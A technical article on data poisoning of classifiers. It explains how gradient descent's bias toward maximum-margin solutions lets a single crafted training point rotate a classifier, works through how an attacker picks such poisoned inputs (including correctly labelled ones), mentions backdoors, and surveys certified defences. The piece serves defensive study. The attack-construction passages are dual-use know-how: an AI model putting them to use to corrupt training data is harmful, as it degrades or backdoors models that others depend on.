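In linear regression, gradient descent stops once the model fits every example, and one poisoned example can determine where it stops. In classification with the logistic loss, the loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after the model fits every example. During this phase, gradient descent tends towards particular classifiers, which may explain why networks that could fit anything still predict well. This bias protects against random label errors under some conditions, but the classifier it leads to depends on the whole training set, including any poisoned examples.

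### The maximum-margin classifier

Let each example have a label y of 1 or −1, and let a linear classifier predict the sign of w·x. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied data that some linear classifier separates perfectly. The logistic loss then has no stationary point at any finite w, because a step in the direction of a separating classifier always lowers the loss on every example. The weights grow without limit, and only their direction matters for the predictions. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction approaches the direction of the solution to

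minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The solution is the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The result holds for any starting point if the step size is small enough. The gradient on an example shrinks like e^(−y(w·x)), so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient. The final direction of w is a combination of only those examples, which are called the support vectors.

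After t steps of gradient descent, the loss is of order 1/t, but the distance between the direction of the weights and its limit is typically of order 1/log t. If both constants are 1, the loss is 0.0001 after 10,000 steps, while the direction is still off by about 0.11. Reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 10^43 steps. The gradient norm can therefore be tiny long before the implicit bias has had its full effect.

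The preferred classifier also depends on the optimizer. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), different optimizers maximise the margin relative to different measures of weight size. For example, studies of Adam on linear models found that it maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight rather than the length of the weight vector.

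### What changes for neural networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalized margin is the smallest margin on any training example divided by ‖w‖^L, so scaling the weights does not change it. Once the training loss is low enough that the network must classify every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

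The direction of the weights tends to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where f(x) is the network's output. At a KKT point, every constraint holds and

w = Σᵢ λᵢ∇(yᵢf(xᵢ)),

where the multipliers λᵢ are at least zero and can be positive only for examples with a margin of exactly 1. This is the first-order condition for a minimum under constraints. For a linear classifier the problem is convex, and the condition guarantees the maximum margin. For a network, it plays the same role as a zero gradient in ordinary nonconvex training.

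Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that the KKT point need not even be a local optimum. Their example has two inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both with the label 1, and a ReLU network with two hidden units. If the first unit starts out active on both inputs with a positive output weight, and the second starts out inactive on both, the second never changes. The first ends up pointing straight up, where it has to be large because both inputs have a small vertical component.

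The squared norm of the resulting weights is 8. A network that used one unit for each input would achieve the same margin with a squared norm of about 3.9, so its normalized margin would be about twice as large. If the vertical components are 0.01 instead of 1/4, the normalized margin is about 50 times smaller than it could be. Such starting points occur with constant probability under standard random initialization.

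Vardi and colleagues also prove that the limit is a global optimum for fully connected linear networks of any depth. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, it is a local optimum if no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. But even a global optimum is only the best solution for the given training set, so a guarantee about the clean test error needs a further argument about the data.

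The margin can also grow very slowly in practice. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a fixed learning rate of 0.01, and its normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the normalized margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss fell below 10^(−800).

### A poisoned point that rotates the classifier

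Suppose the correct label is the sign of an input's first coordinate. The clean examples are (2, 0) with the label 1 and (−2, 0) with the label −1. The maximum-margin weights are (0.5, 0), which classify every input correctly. Now add one poisoned example, (−1, 1) with the label 1. The constraints become

2w₁ ≥ 1 and −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1,

so w₁ must be at least 0.5 and w₂ at least 1.5. The new solution is (0.5, 1.5), which is 71.6 degrees away from the old one. If fresh inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the classifier gets 71.6/180, or about 40%, of them wrong. It still classifies both clean training examples correctly with the same margin as before, and the clean loss and its gradient still tend to zero.

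Changing the optimizer does not help here. Every solution that meets the constraints has w₁ ≥ 0.5 and w₂ ≥ 1.5, so (0.5, 1.5) minimizes both the L2 norm and the L∞ norm.

The poisoned example's share of the data also doesn't affect the final direction, because a thousand copies of each clean example would impose the same two constraints. A smaller share only delays the rotation. Once the model has fitted the poisoned example, its margin on that example after t steps is about log(εt/1.5), where ε is the corruption fraction and the step size is 1. The table shows approximate values for ε = 1%, starting from zero weights.

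| Steps | Angle from the correct direction | Clean test error | Clean loss | Clean gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45° | 25% | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 62° | 35% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 66° | 37% | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| Limit | 71.6° | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The clean gradient shrinks while the test error rises. With a hundred times less poison (0.01%), the angle is still about 58 degrees after a million steps, and the test error is still 32%.

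A filter could find the poison in this case. Because there are few poisoned examples, each needs a gradient about 1/ε times as long as a clean one's to keep the weights moving in the final direction. At 1% corruption, the ratio is about 100, even after the model has fitted all the examples. A filter with a fixed threshold could still miss the poison, because after 10,000 steps a poisoned example's gradient is only about 0.02 long. A filter that compares gradients with each other would detect the poison, but it might also remove rare clean examples.

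Removing the poison after 10,000 steps would not repair the model in practice. By then w₂ is about 8.8, and the clean examples have no effect on it. If training continues on clean data alone, w₁ grows like half the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction eventually returns to the correct one, as the theorem guarantees, but getting within 10 degrees takes more than 10^42 steps. The learner would have to restart from small weights or use weight decay, which shrinks w₂ because the clean examples do not push it back up.

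### Which directions can the attacker use?

The attack needs a direction that the clean training examples leave undetermined but that fresh inputs vary along. In general, let ŵ be the maximum-margin classifier for the clean data and let u be a unit vector at right angles to every clean input. The attacker adds an example with the label 1 whose input is

−a·ŵ/‖ŵ‖ + b·u,

where a and b are positive. The maximum-margin solution becomes ŵ + c·u, with c = (1 + a‖ŵ‖)/b. The example above has a = b = 1 and ‖ŵ‖ = 0.5, which gives c = 1.5. A smaller b has a larger effect. With b = 0.1, the poisoned point is (−1, 0.1), the weights are (0.5, 15) and the test error is about 49%.

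The attacker does not need a wrong label. The input (1, 1) has the correct label 1, but adding it to the two clean examples changes the maximum-margin weights to (0.5, 0.5). This rotates the classifier by 45 degrees and gives an error of 25%. An ordinary sample would probably also contain inputs with a negative second coordinate, which would rotate the classifier back.

More varied clean data can remove the undetermined directions. If 100 clean inputs point in uniformly random directions in the plane, a classifier that fits them all can rotate by only about 1.8 degrees to either side on average. Its test error is then at most about 1%, whatever poison the attacker chooses. A linear classifier with two weights could no longer fit both the clean data and (−1, 1) with the label 1. But with more weights than clean examples, some direction is always undetermined, and the attack works if fresh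 inputs vary enough along it.

Shortcuts, which are features that agree with the label in the training data but not in general, are a natural case of the same problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) analyses training sets in which an imperfect check has accepted some wrong examples. In one case, the maximum-margin classifier relies only on shortcuts that agree with the label in every training example, genuine or wrongly accepted, so it has zero accuracy on inputs where those shortcuts point to the wrong label. In another case, the classifier keeps some weight on the genuine feature despite a wrongly accepted example, so the outcome depends on which examples the check accepts.

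### When the margin does protect against wrong labels

The best positive result starts directly from the KKT conditions, so it doesn't matter whether training finds the largest margin. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, assume that the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and have similar lengths. They prove that every KKT point of a two-layer leaky ReLU network then has the same decision boundary as a linear classifier of the form

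Σᵢ sᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where all the coefficients sᵢ are positive and of similar size. The network behaves much like a plain average of its training examples, so a mislabelled example has about as much influence as a correct one. The theorem holds for any width and any initialization.

Such a classifier can fit wrong labels and still predict well. Suppose the two classes are clusters centred at μ and −μ, with standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions. The average has a part along μ, which is useful for every input, and a part that comes from the noise in the training inputs. With d = 1,000,000, n = 100 examples and ‖μ‖ = 30, the useful part contributes about 900 to an input's score. Up to constants, the noise part contributes about 10,000 to the score of each training example, always in favour of its given label, so the classifier fits even the mislabelled ones. On a fresh input the noise part contributes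 about 100, so the useful part decides the prediction.

For linear classifiers, the theorem allows up to 49% of labels to be wrong. For leaky ReLU networks, the limit is 49% times γ², where γ is the slope for negative inputs. This is about 12% for γ = 0.5 but only 0.49% for γ = 0.1. Each label must be flipped at random with the same probability. The 2022 theorem by Frei and colleagues lets an adversary vary this probability, but the error rate must be below an unspecified constant.

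Both theorems assume clean inputs. An attacker who chooses inputs can break the condition that all examples have similar influence. If the inputs are orthogonal, each example's coefficient in the linear classifier is 1/‖x‖², so short poisoned inputs do the most damage, as in linear regression.

Recent work has extended these results, but mainly to more kinds of clean data. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* that maximum-margin classifiers can fit noisy labels harmlessly for a much wider range of input distributions than before. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) adds an intercept. Gradient descent then also penalises the size of the intercept, so it no longer finds the standard maximum-margin classifier.

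*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, October 2026) does allow an adversary to choose the wrong labels, but it replaces gradient descent with random sampling. Madhow and Wang draw a network uniformly at random from all those with bounded weights that fit the training data. If a much smaller network can represent the true function, there are many ways to embed that smaller network in the larger one, so networks that predict well take up most of the volume being sampled. This strengthens the case for the volume hypothesis, at least for functions that small networks can represent.

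The adversary in their theorem sees all the inputs and changes up to m of the n labels by a bounded amount. The random network must fit the changed labels too. If a constant share ε of the labels is corrupted, the probability of a wrong prediction on a fresh input is at most of order Wε, up to logarithmic factors, where W is the network's width. At a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about 0.1% of the labels are corrupted. It also assumes clean inputs, and no corresponding result covers networks trained by gradient descent.

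### Does a preference for flat minima help?

Theory also suggests that SGD tends to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the training loss. If flat minima had low test error, this tendency could steer training away from bad models.

A bias towards flat minima cannot close the gap in the example with the rotated classifier, because the clean loss there depends only on w₁ and so is exactly as flat at (0.5, 1.5) as at (0.5, 0). Logistic loss adds another problem, since scaling up any classifier that fits its training data makes the loss as flat as we like. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) therefore normalises the networks' outputs in some of its measurements. It also uses a measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, that stays the same when the weights of different layers are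 rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged.

Even with these corrections, sharpness was a poor guide to test error. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. When the outputs were not normalised, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. Among 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on a single dataset, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test set where errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

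Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among networks that shared the same data augmentation settings, flatter ones had lower test error. Across all settings, however, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with normalised outputs and −0.36 without. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, which can raise or lower test error depending on the task.

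All these models were trained on clean data, so the study does not show whether flatness could separate a clean model from a poisoned one. The differences among these models are also smaller than the gap between a good model and one that an attacker has ruined.

Theory gives no general guarantee either. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) proves that flatness implies low test error for some two-layer ReLU networks, but shows that for others, some of the flattest models generalize badly. In some of the latter cases, algorithms that seek flat minima still found models that generalize well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

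*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) proves that flat minima can generalize poorly even when the loss is smooth and convex. The paper uses a very strong definition of flatness, which requires the loss to be exactly zero throughout a ball around the minimum. It constructs a problem in which one such minimum of the training loss has a population loss of constant size, however large the sample, while a sharp minimum generalizes optimally.

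Algorithms designed to find flat minima can generalize worse than ordinary gradient descent. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a distance r uphill, then uses the gradient from there to update the original weights. Schliserman and colleagues show that its population loss can be of order η²r²T after T steps of size η. With a step size of 1 and 10,000 steps, r = 0.01 is enough for the population loss to be of constant size even though the training loss is small. Ordinary gradient descent generalizes optimally in the same setting.

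The strongest evidence for flatness as a defence is still that training on mislabelled data leads to minima with smaller volume. Fan and colleagues also found that SAM led to minima with larger volume and modestly better test accuracy. But in modular arithmetic, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500 greatly improved test accuracy while the volume shrank.

These comparisons measure volume on the clean training data. An attacker changes the loss that training minimises, so a model that gets the poisoned examples wrong may no longer be at a minimum. In that case, a preference for flat minima only helps to choose among models that fit the poison.

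## What kind of guarantee does bound clean test error?

The implicit bias of gradient descent does not rule out bad models when an attacker chooses some of the training inputs. A guarantee about test error therefore has to concern the loss or the predictions themselves. Several kinds of guarantee do this, with different assumptions and drawbacks.

### Algorithmic stability

To define algorithmic stability exactly, let S and S′ be two clean training sets that differ in one example, and let A(S) be the model that training on S produces. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant u if, for every possible test example z,

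E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ u,

where ℓ is the loss and the expectation covers the randomness in training. On average over clean samples, the population loss F and the clean empirical loss F_S then differ by at most u at the trained parameters w. This matters because the excess loss splits into two parts:

E[F(w) − inf F] ≤ E[F(w) − F_S(w)] + E[F_S(w) − inf F_S].

Stability bounds the first term on the right, the generalization error. The second term, the optimization error, is how far the clean empirical loss is above its minimum.

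Boudou and colleagues calculate u for distributed training in which f of n workers misbehave and each honest worker holds m examples. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, no gradient is longer than C, and training takes T steps of size η. If the misbehaving workers can only poison their data, then

u ≤ 2ηC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)).

This holds for SMEA, a robust rule that averages the set of n − f gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. With 100 workers, 500 examples per worker, C = 1, and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the bound is 0.0004 if no workers misbehave and 0.2 if one is poisoned.

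The extra term comes from the robust rule. It does not come from the attacker reacting to the changed example, because the poisoned data are the same in both runs. Suppose three workers send the gradients 0, −1 and 0.99, and the rule averages the closest two, which gives 0.495. If one changed example moves the first gradient to −0.02, the closest two are now −0.02 and −1, and the average jumps to −0.51. Boudou and colleagues prove that the f/(n − f) term is unavoidable for SMEA, and they leave open whether another robust rule can avoid it.

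Workers who can send arbitrary messages do more harm than workers who can only poison their data, because they can watch the honest workers and change their behaviour when one honest example changes. When at least a third of the workers are corrupt, Boudou and colleagues construct an attack that raises the f/(n − f) term to order √(f/(n − 2f)). With 49 of 100 workers corrupt, the two terms are about 0.96 and 4.9. Below a third, nobody has proved that the difference is more than a constant factor. Restricting an attacker to poisoning helps generalization, although it barely improves the optimization guarantee.

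For nonconvex losses the stability bound is much weaker. Boudou and colleagues prove one for SGD with a step size that shrinks at least as fast as c/(Lt), where t counts the steps and L limits how fast the gradient changes. For c = 1 and losses between 0 and M, it is

u ≤ 2√((2C²/L) · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)) · MT/m).

With C = L = M = 1 and one poisoned worker in 100, this is 0.28 after one pass through the data and reaches 1, the largest possible loss, after about 12 passes. They add that full-batch gradient descent has no meaningful stability guarantee for nonconvex losses, because the changed example affects every step.

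Even a perfect stability bound would not limit the optimization error. An algorithm that returns the same weights whatever its data has u = 0, and so does one that always ends at the same bad minimum. Robust optimization theory bounds the optimization error under convexity or gradient domination. Without either condition, it bounds a gradient norm, which is not a term in the split.

The learner can sometimes bound the optimization error after training. If the loss is never negative, the clean empirical loss is at most the average loss on all the training data divided by 1 − ε. A network that fits all the training data, including the poison, therefore has almost no optimization error. Its clean test error then depends almost entirely on the generalization term, which can be large, as it was for the networks that fitted random labels on CIFAR-10.

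### Voting over separately trained models

Voting gives a guarantee that does not depend on which parameters training reaches. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains one network on each part, and lets the networks vote on every test input. An example's part depends only on the example itself (for images, on the sum of its pixel values), so adding or removing one example changes one part and at most one vote.

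If 35 of 50 networks vote for "cat" and 14 for "dog", the lead is 21 votes. Each changed vote reduces the lead by at most 2, so adding or removing up to 10 examples cannot change the prediction. Replacing an image counts as one removal and one addition. The guarantee holds even if poisoning sends a network to the worst basin in its loss landscape, because each network has only one vote.

The guarantee holds for whatever dataset the learner has, even a poisoned one. If the attacker made at most 10 changes, an ensemble trained on the clean data would also have predicted "cat". The guarantee doesn't ensure that "cat" is correct, so Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose predictions no attack of a given size can change. The table shows the attack size at which this share falls to half.

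| Dataset | Networks | Attacker can | Accuracy without attack | Attack size at 50% certified accuracy | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | add or remove images | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | add or remove images | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | add or remove images | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | add or remove images | 89.2% | 20 | 0.05% |
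| MNIST | 3,000 | change labels | 93.9% | 645 | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | change labels | 89.0% | 392 | 0.78% |

The CIFAR-10 result for added images is far from useful at 1% corruption, or 500 images. An ensemble of k networks can certify at most k/2 changes, so certifying 500 would require at least 1,000 networks, each trained on about 50 images. Such networks had an accuracy of 23%, and their ensemble reached only 44.5% without any attack. Label changes are easier to withstand because, if the attacker doesn't change the images, every network can first learn features from all of them without their labels.

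*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the method, but there may be little left to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples a dataset can tolerate for a given prediction is of order N/m₀, where N is the dataset's size and m₀ is the number of examples the most data-efficient learner needs for that prediction. If this is true, voting with such a learner is optimal up to a constant factor. Under the conjecture, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate only about 50 poisoned examples for an input that takes 1,000 examples to learn.

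Random subsampling can also give a guarantee. Suppose each network in a vote trains on 500 images drawn at random, with replacement, from 50,000, and the attacker has changed 50 of these. A draw misses every changed image with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The attack can therefore change each class's expected share of the votes by at most about 39 percentage points, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 79 points.

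*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines such subsampling with random noise in the images and labels. The noise helps against an attacker who can change each image only slightly. Its certificates cover attackers with separate limits on how many examples they change, how much they change each one and how much they change the test input.

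### Bounds on every model that training could reach

Voting requires many networks. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead train a single network and compute an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could produce. All the intervals start with zero width at the initial weights. Each training step then widens them:

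1. Bound the gradient of each example in the batch over all parameters inside the current intervals.
2. Allow a fixed number of examples in the batch to be poisoned, and choose the most harmful ones separately for each parameter.
3. Move the ends of each interval by the most extreme updates that result.

At the end of training, the intervals contain every model that the attacker could have produced, whichever basin it is in. The worst test error over the intervals is therefore an upper bound on the test error under any attack within the limit. The method does not require a convex loss, and it typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the learner must also clip the per-example gradients.

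The method's bounds are loose. In the earlier example, the clean loss is 0.08(1 − cos w), the attacker's push is limited to 0.05, and the step size is 1. The attacker can never move training past w ≈ 0.68, where the slope reaches 0.05. But an interval from −a to a grows at each end by 0.05 + 0.08 sin a per step (while a is below π/2), because the method adds the attacker's push at one end to the clean gradient at the other. After about 54 steps the interval includes the next minimum at 2π, which no attacker can reach.

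Sosnin and colleagues say that useful bounds often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and that the bounds are weaker for deep networks and for problems with many classes. Against label changes on MNIST, their method never beat a vote among 3,000 networks. It did better when they fine-tuned only the dense layer of a small network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. Without poisoned data, fine-tuning improved on the pre-trained network, and the certified accuracy stayed above the pre-trained network's accuracy until about 600 of the 6,000 labels in each batch could be wrong.

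*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of chosen examples) in one framework. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact certificates.

### Kernel certificates for wide networks

As a network's layers become wider, training it becomes equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities between the test input and the training examples. The similarity is the neural tangent kernel, the average inner product of the network's gradients on two inputs at random initialization. The training problem is then convex, so poisoned data cannot move training to a second basin, and one can compute the worst attack.

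In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) do this for label changes. They combine the attack and the training problem into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program quickly becomes harder to solve as the number of labels grows, so the experiments use small graphs, such as a citation network with 20 labelled papers.

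Changing 5% of those labels means changing one. After the worst such change, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust graph network, 52.8% for another graph network, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that did not use the graph. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a similar program for attacks on the inputs, but it bounds the changes in the kernel instead of computing them exactly.

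These figures are computed as if the attacker could choose a different label change for each test input. Clean test error depends on the effect of a single poisoned training set on all the test inputs together, which is milder. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a guarantee for this collective case. With 20% of the labels changed, the input-by-input method could certify nothing, but the collective method showed that more than 40% of the predictions would stay the same for every graph network they compared. Voting certificates also treat each input separately, so they too may overstate the damage to average accuracy.

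Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, make the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. They regularise the kernel classifier so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels are. For two classes, the prediction is then the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢQᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label of example i (1 or −1) and Qᵢ is its similarity to the test input. Changing a label reverses the sign of its term. The best attack is therefore to change the labels with the largest terms in favour of the current prediction until the sum changes sign, and the number of changes needed is the exact certificate.

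A single model of this kind kept some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with up to 1,000 wrong labels (2%), while Levine and Feizi's voting method certified nothing beyond 500. Splitting the data into more parts can also weaken the guarantee. With a different kernel model, the median certificate fell from 219 label changes with 10 parts to 173 with 1,000 parts.

Unlike an ordinary network trained on images, the CIFAR-10 model has one hidden layer without a nonlinear activation, and its inputs are features that another network learned from unlabelled images, which the certificate assumes to be clean. The certificate is only approximate for networks of finite width. With high probability, the output of a network whose narrowest layer has width h differs from the kernel prediction by at most order (log h)/√h. Ignoring constants, this is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million.

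### Measuring the error directly

The simplest guarantee comes from a test set. Suppose the learner sets aside 10,000 clean examples and does not use them for training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, puts the measured error within

√(log(2/0.05)/(2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points, of the clean test error with at least 95% probability. It makes no difference whether the loss is convex, how many parameters the model has, or what the attacker did to the training data. The one condition is that nobody used the held-out examples to choose the model. If the learner uses them to compare 1,000 models, the margin for all the models together grows to 2.3 points.

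Some of the held-out examples may be corrupted too. Each example adds either 0 or 1/10,000 to the measured error, so an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the held-out set can shift the result by at most ε. With 1% corruption, the total margin is 2.4 points. Splitting the collected data at random keeps the corrupted share of the held-out set close to that of the whole.

A held-out set of this size would reveal the 14-point drop in accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues caused on CIFAR-10, but it might not reveal a one-point drop. To notice a drop, the learner also needs to know roughly what accuracy clean data would have given.

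Measuring a model's error does not repair the model. It can identify the best of several candidates, as in the halfspace algorithm, but this helps only if at least one of them is good. Retraining on the same data would probably give another bad model, since the poison that Engstrom and colleagues made also worked on new networks. The measured error also does not show which training examples caused the damage.

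An attack on chosen inputs may not show up in the average error. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish attacks that lower a model's overall performance from attacks that change its predictions on particular inputs, and treat backdoors as examples of the second kind. If an attacker makes a model fail on a kind of input that accounts for 0.1% of the data, the test error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, well inside the margin, and a backdoor may not raise it at all.

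Certificates for individual predictions are more useful here. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger alone does not fool an ensemble trained on clean data.

### What to report besides a gradient norm

Because its authors know which examples they poisoned, a paper on robust nonconvex training can and should report:

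- The clean test error with its margin of error, next to that of the same network trained on the clean data alone and on the poisoned data with plain averaging. The difference shows how much damage the defence prevented and how much remains.
- The clean empirical loss, the clean gradient norm and the clean test error throughout training. A rising test error alongside a small clean gradient would be direct evidence of the gap.
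- The gradient spread σ and the actual gradient error, along with the numerical value of the theorem's bound, which may be too large to exclude even the untrained network.
- The attacker's access and limits, and results for several random seeds and optimizers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* cites evidence that evaluation settings greatly affect how well many attacks work. At least one attack should target the defence itself.
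- What happens when training continues on clean data after the attack. A model that stays bad while its clean gradient is small has probably settled in a worse basin or on a plateau, while one that recovers quickly was only held away from a good solution.
- The error on rare classes and on any inputs that the attacker chose, since the average can hide both.
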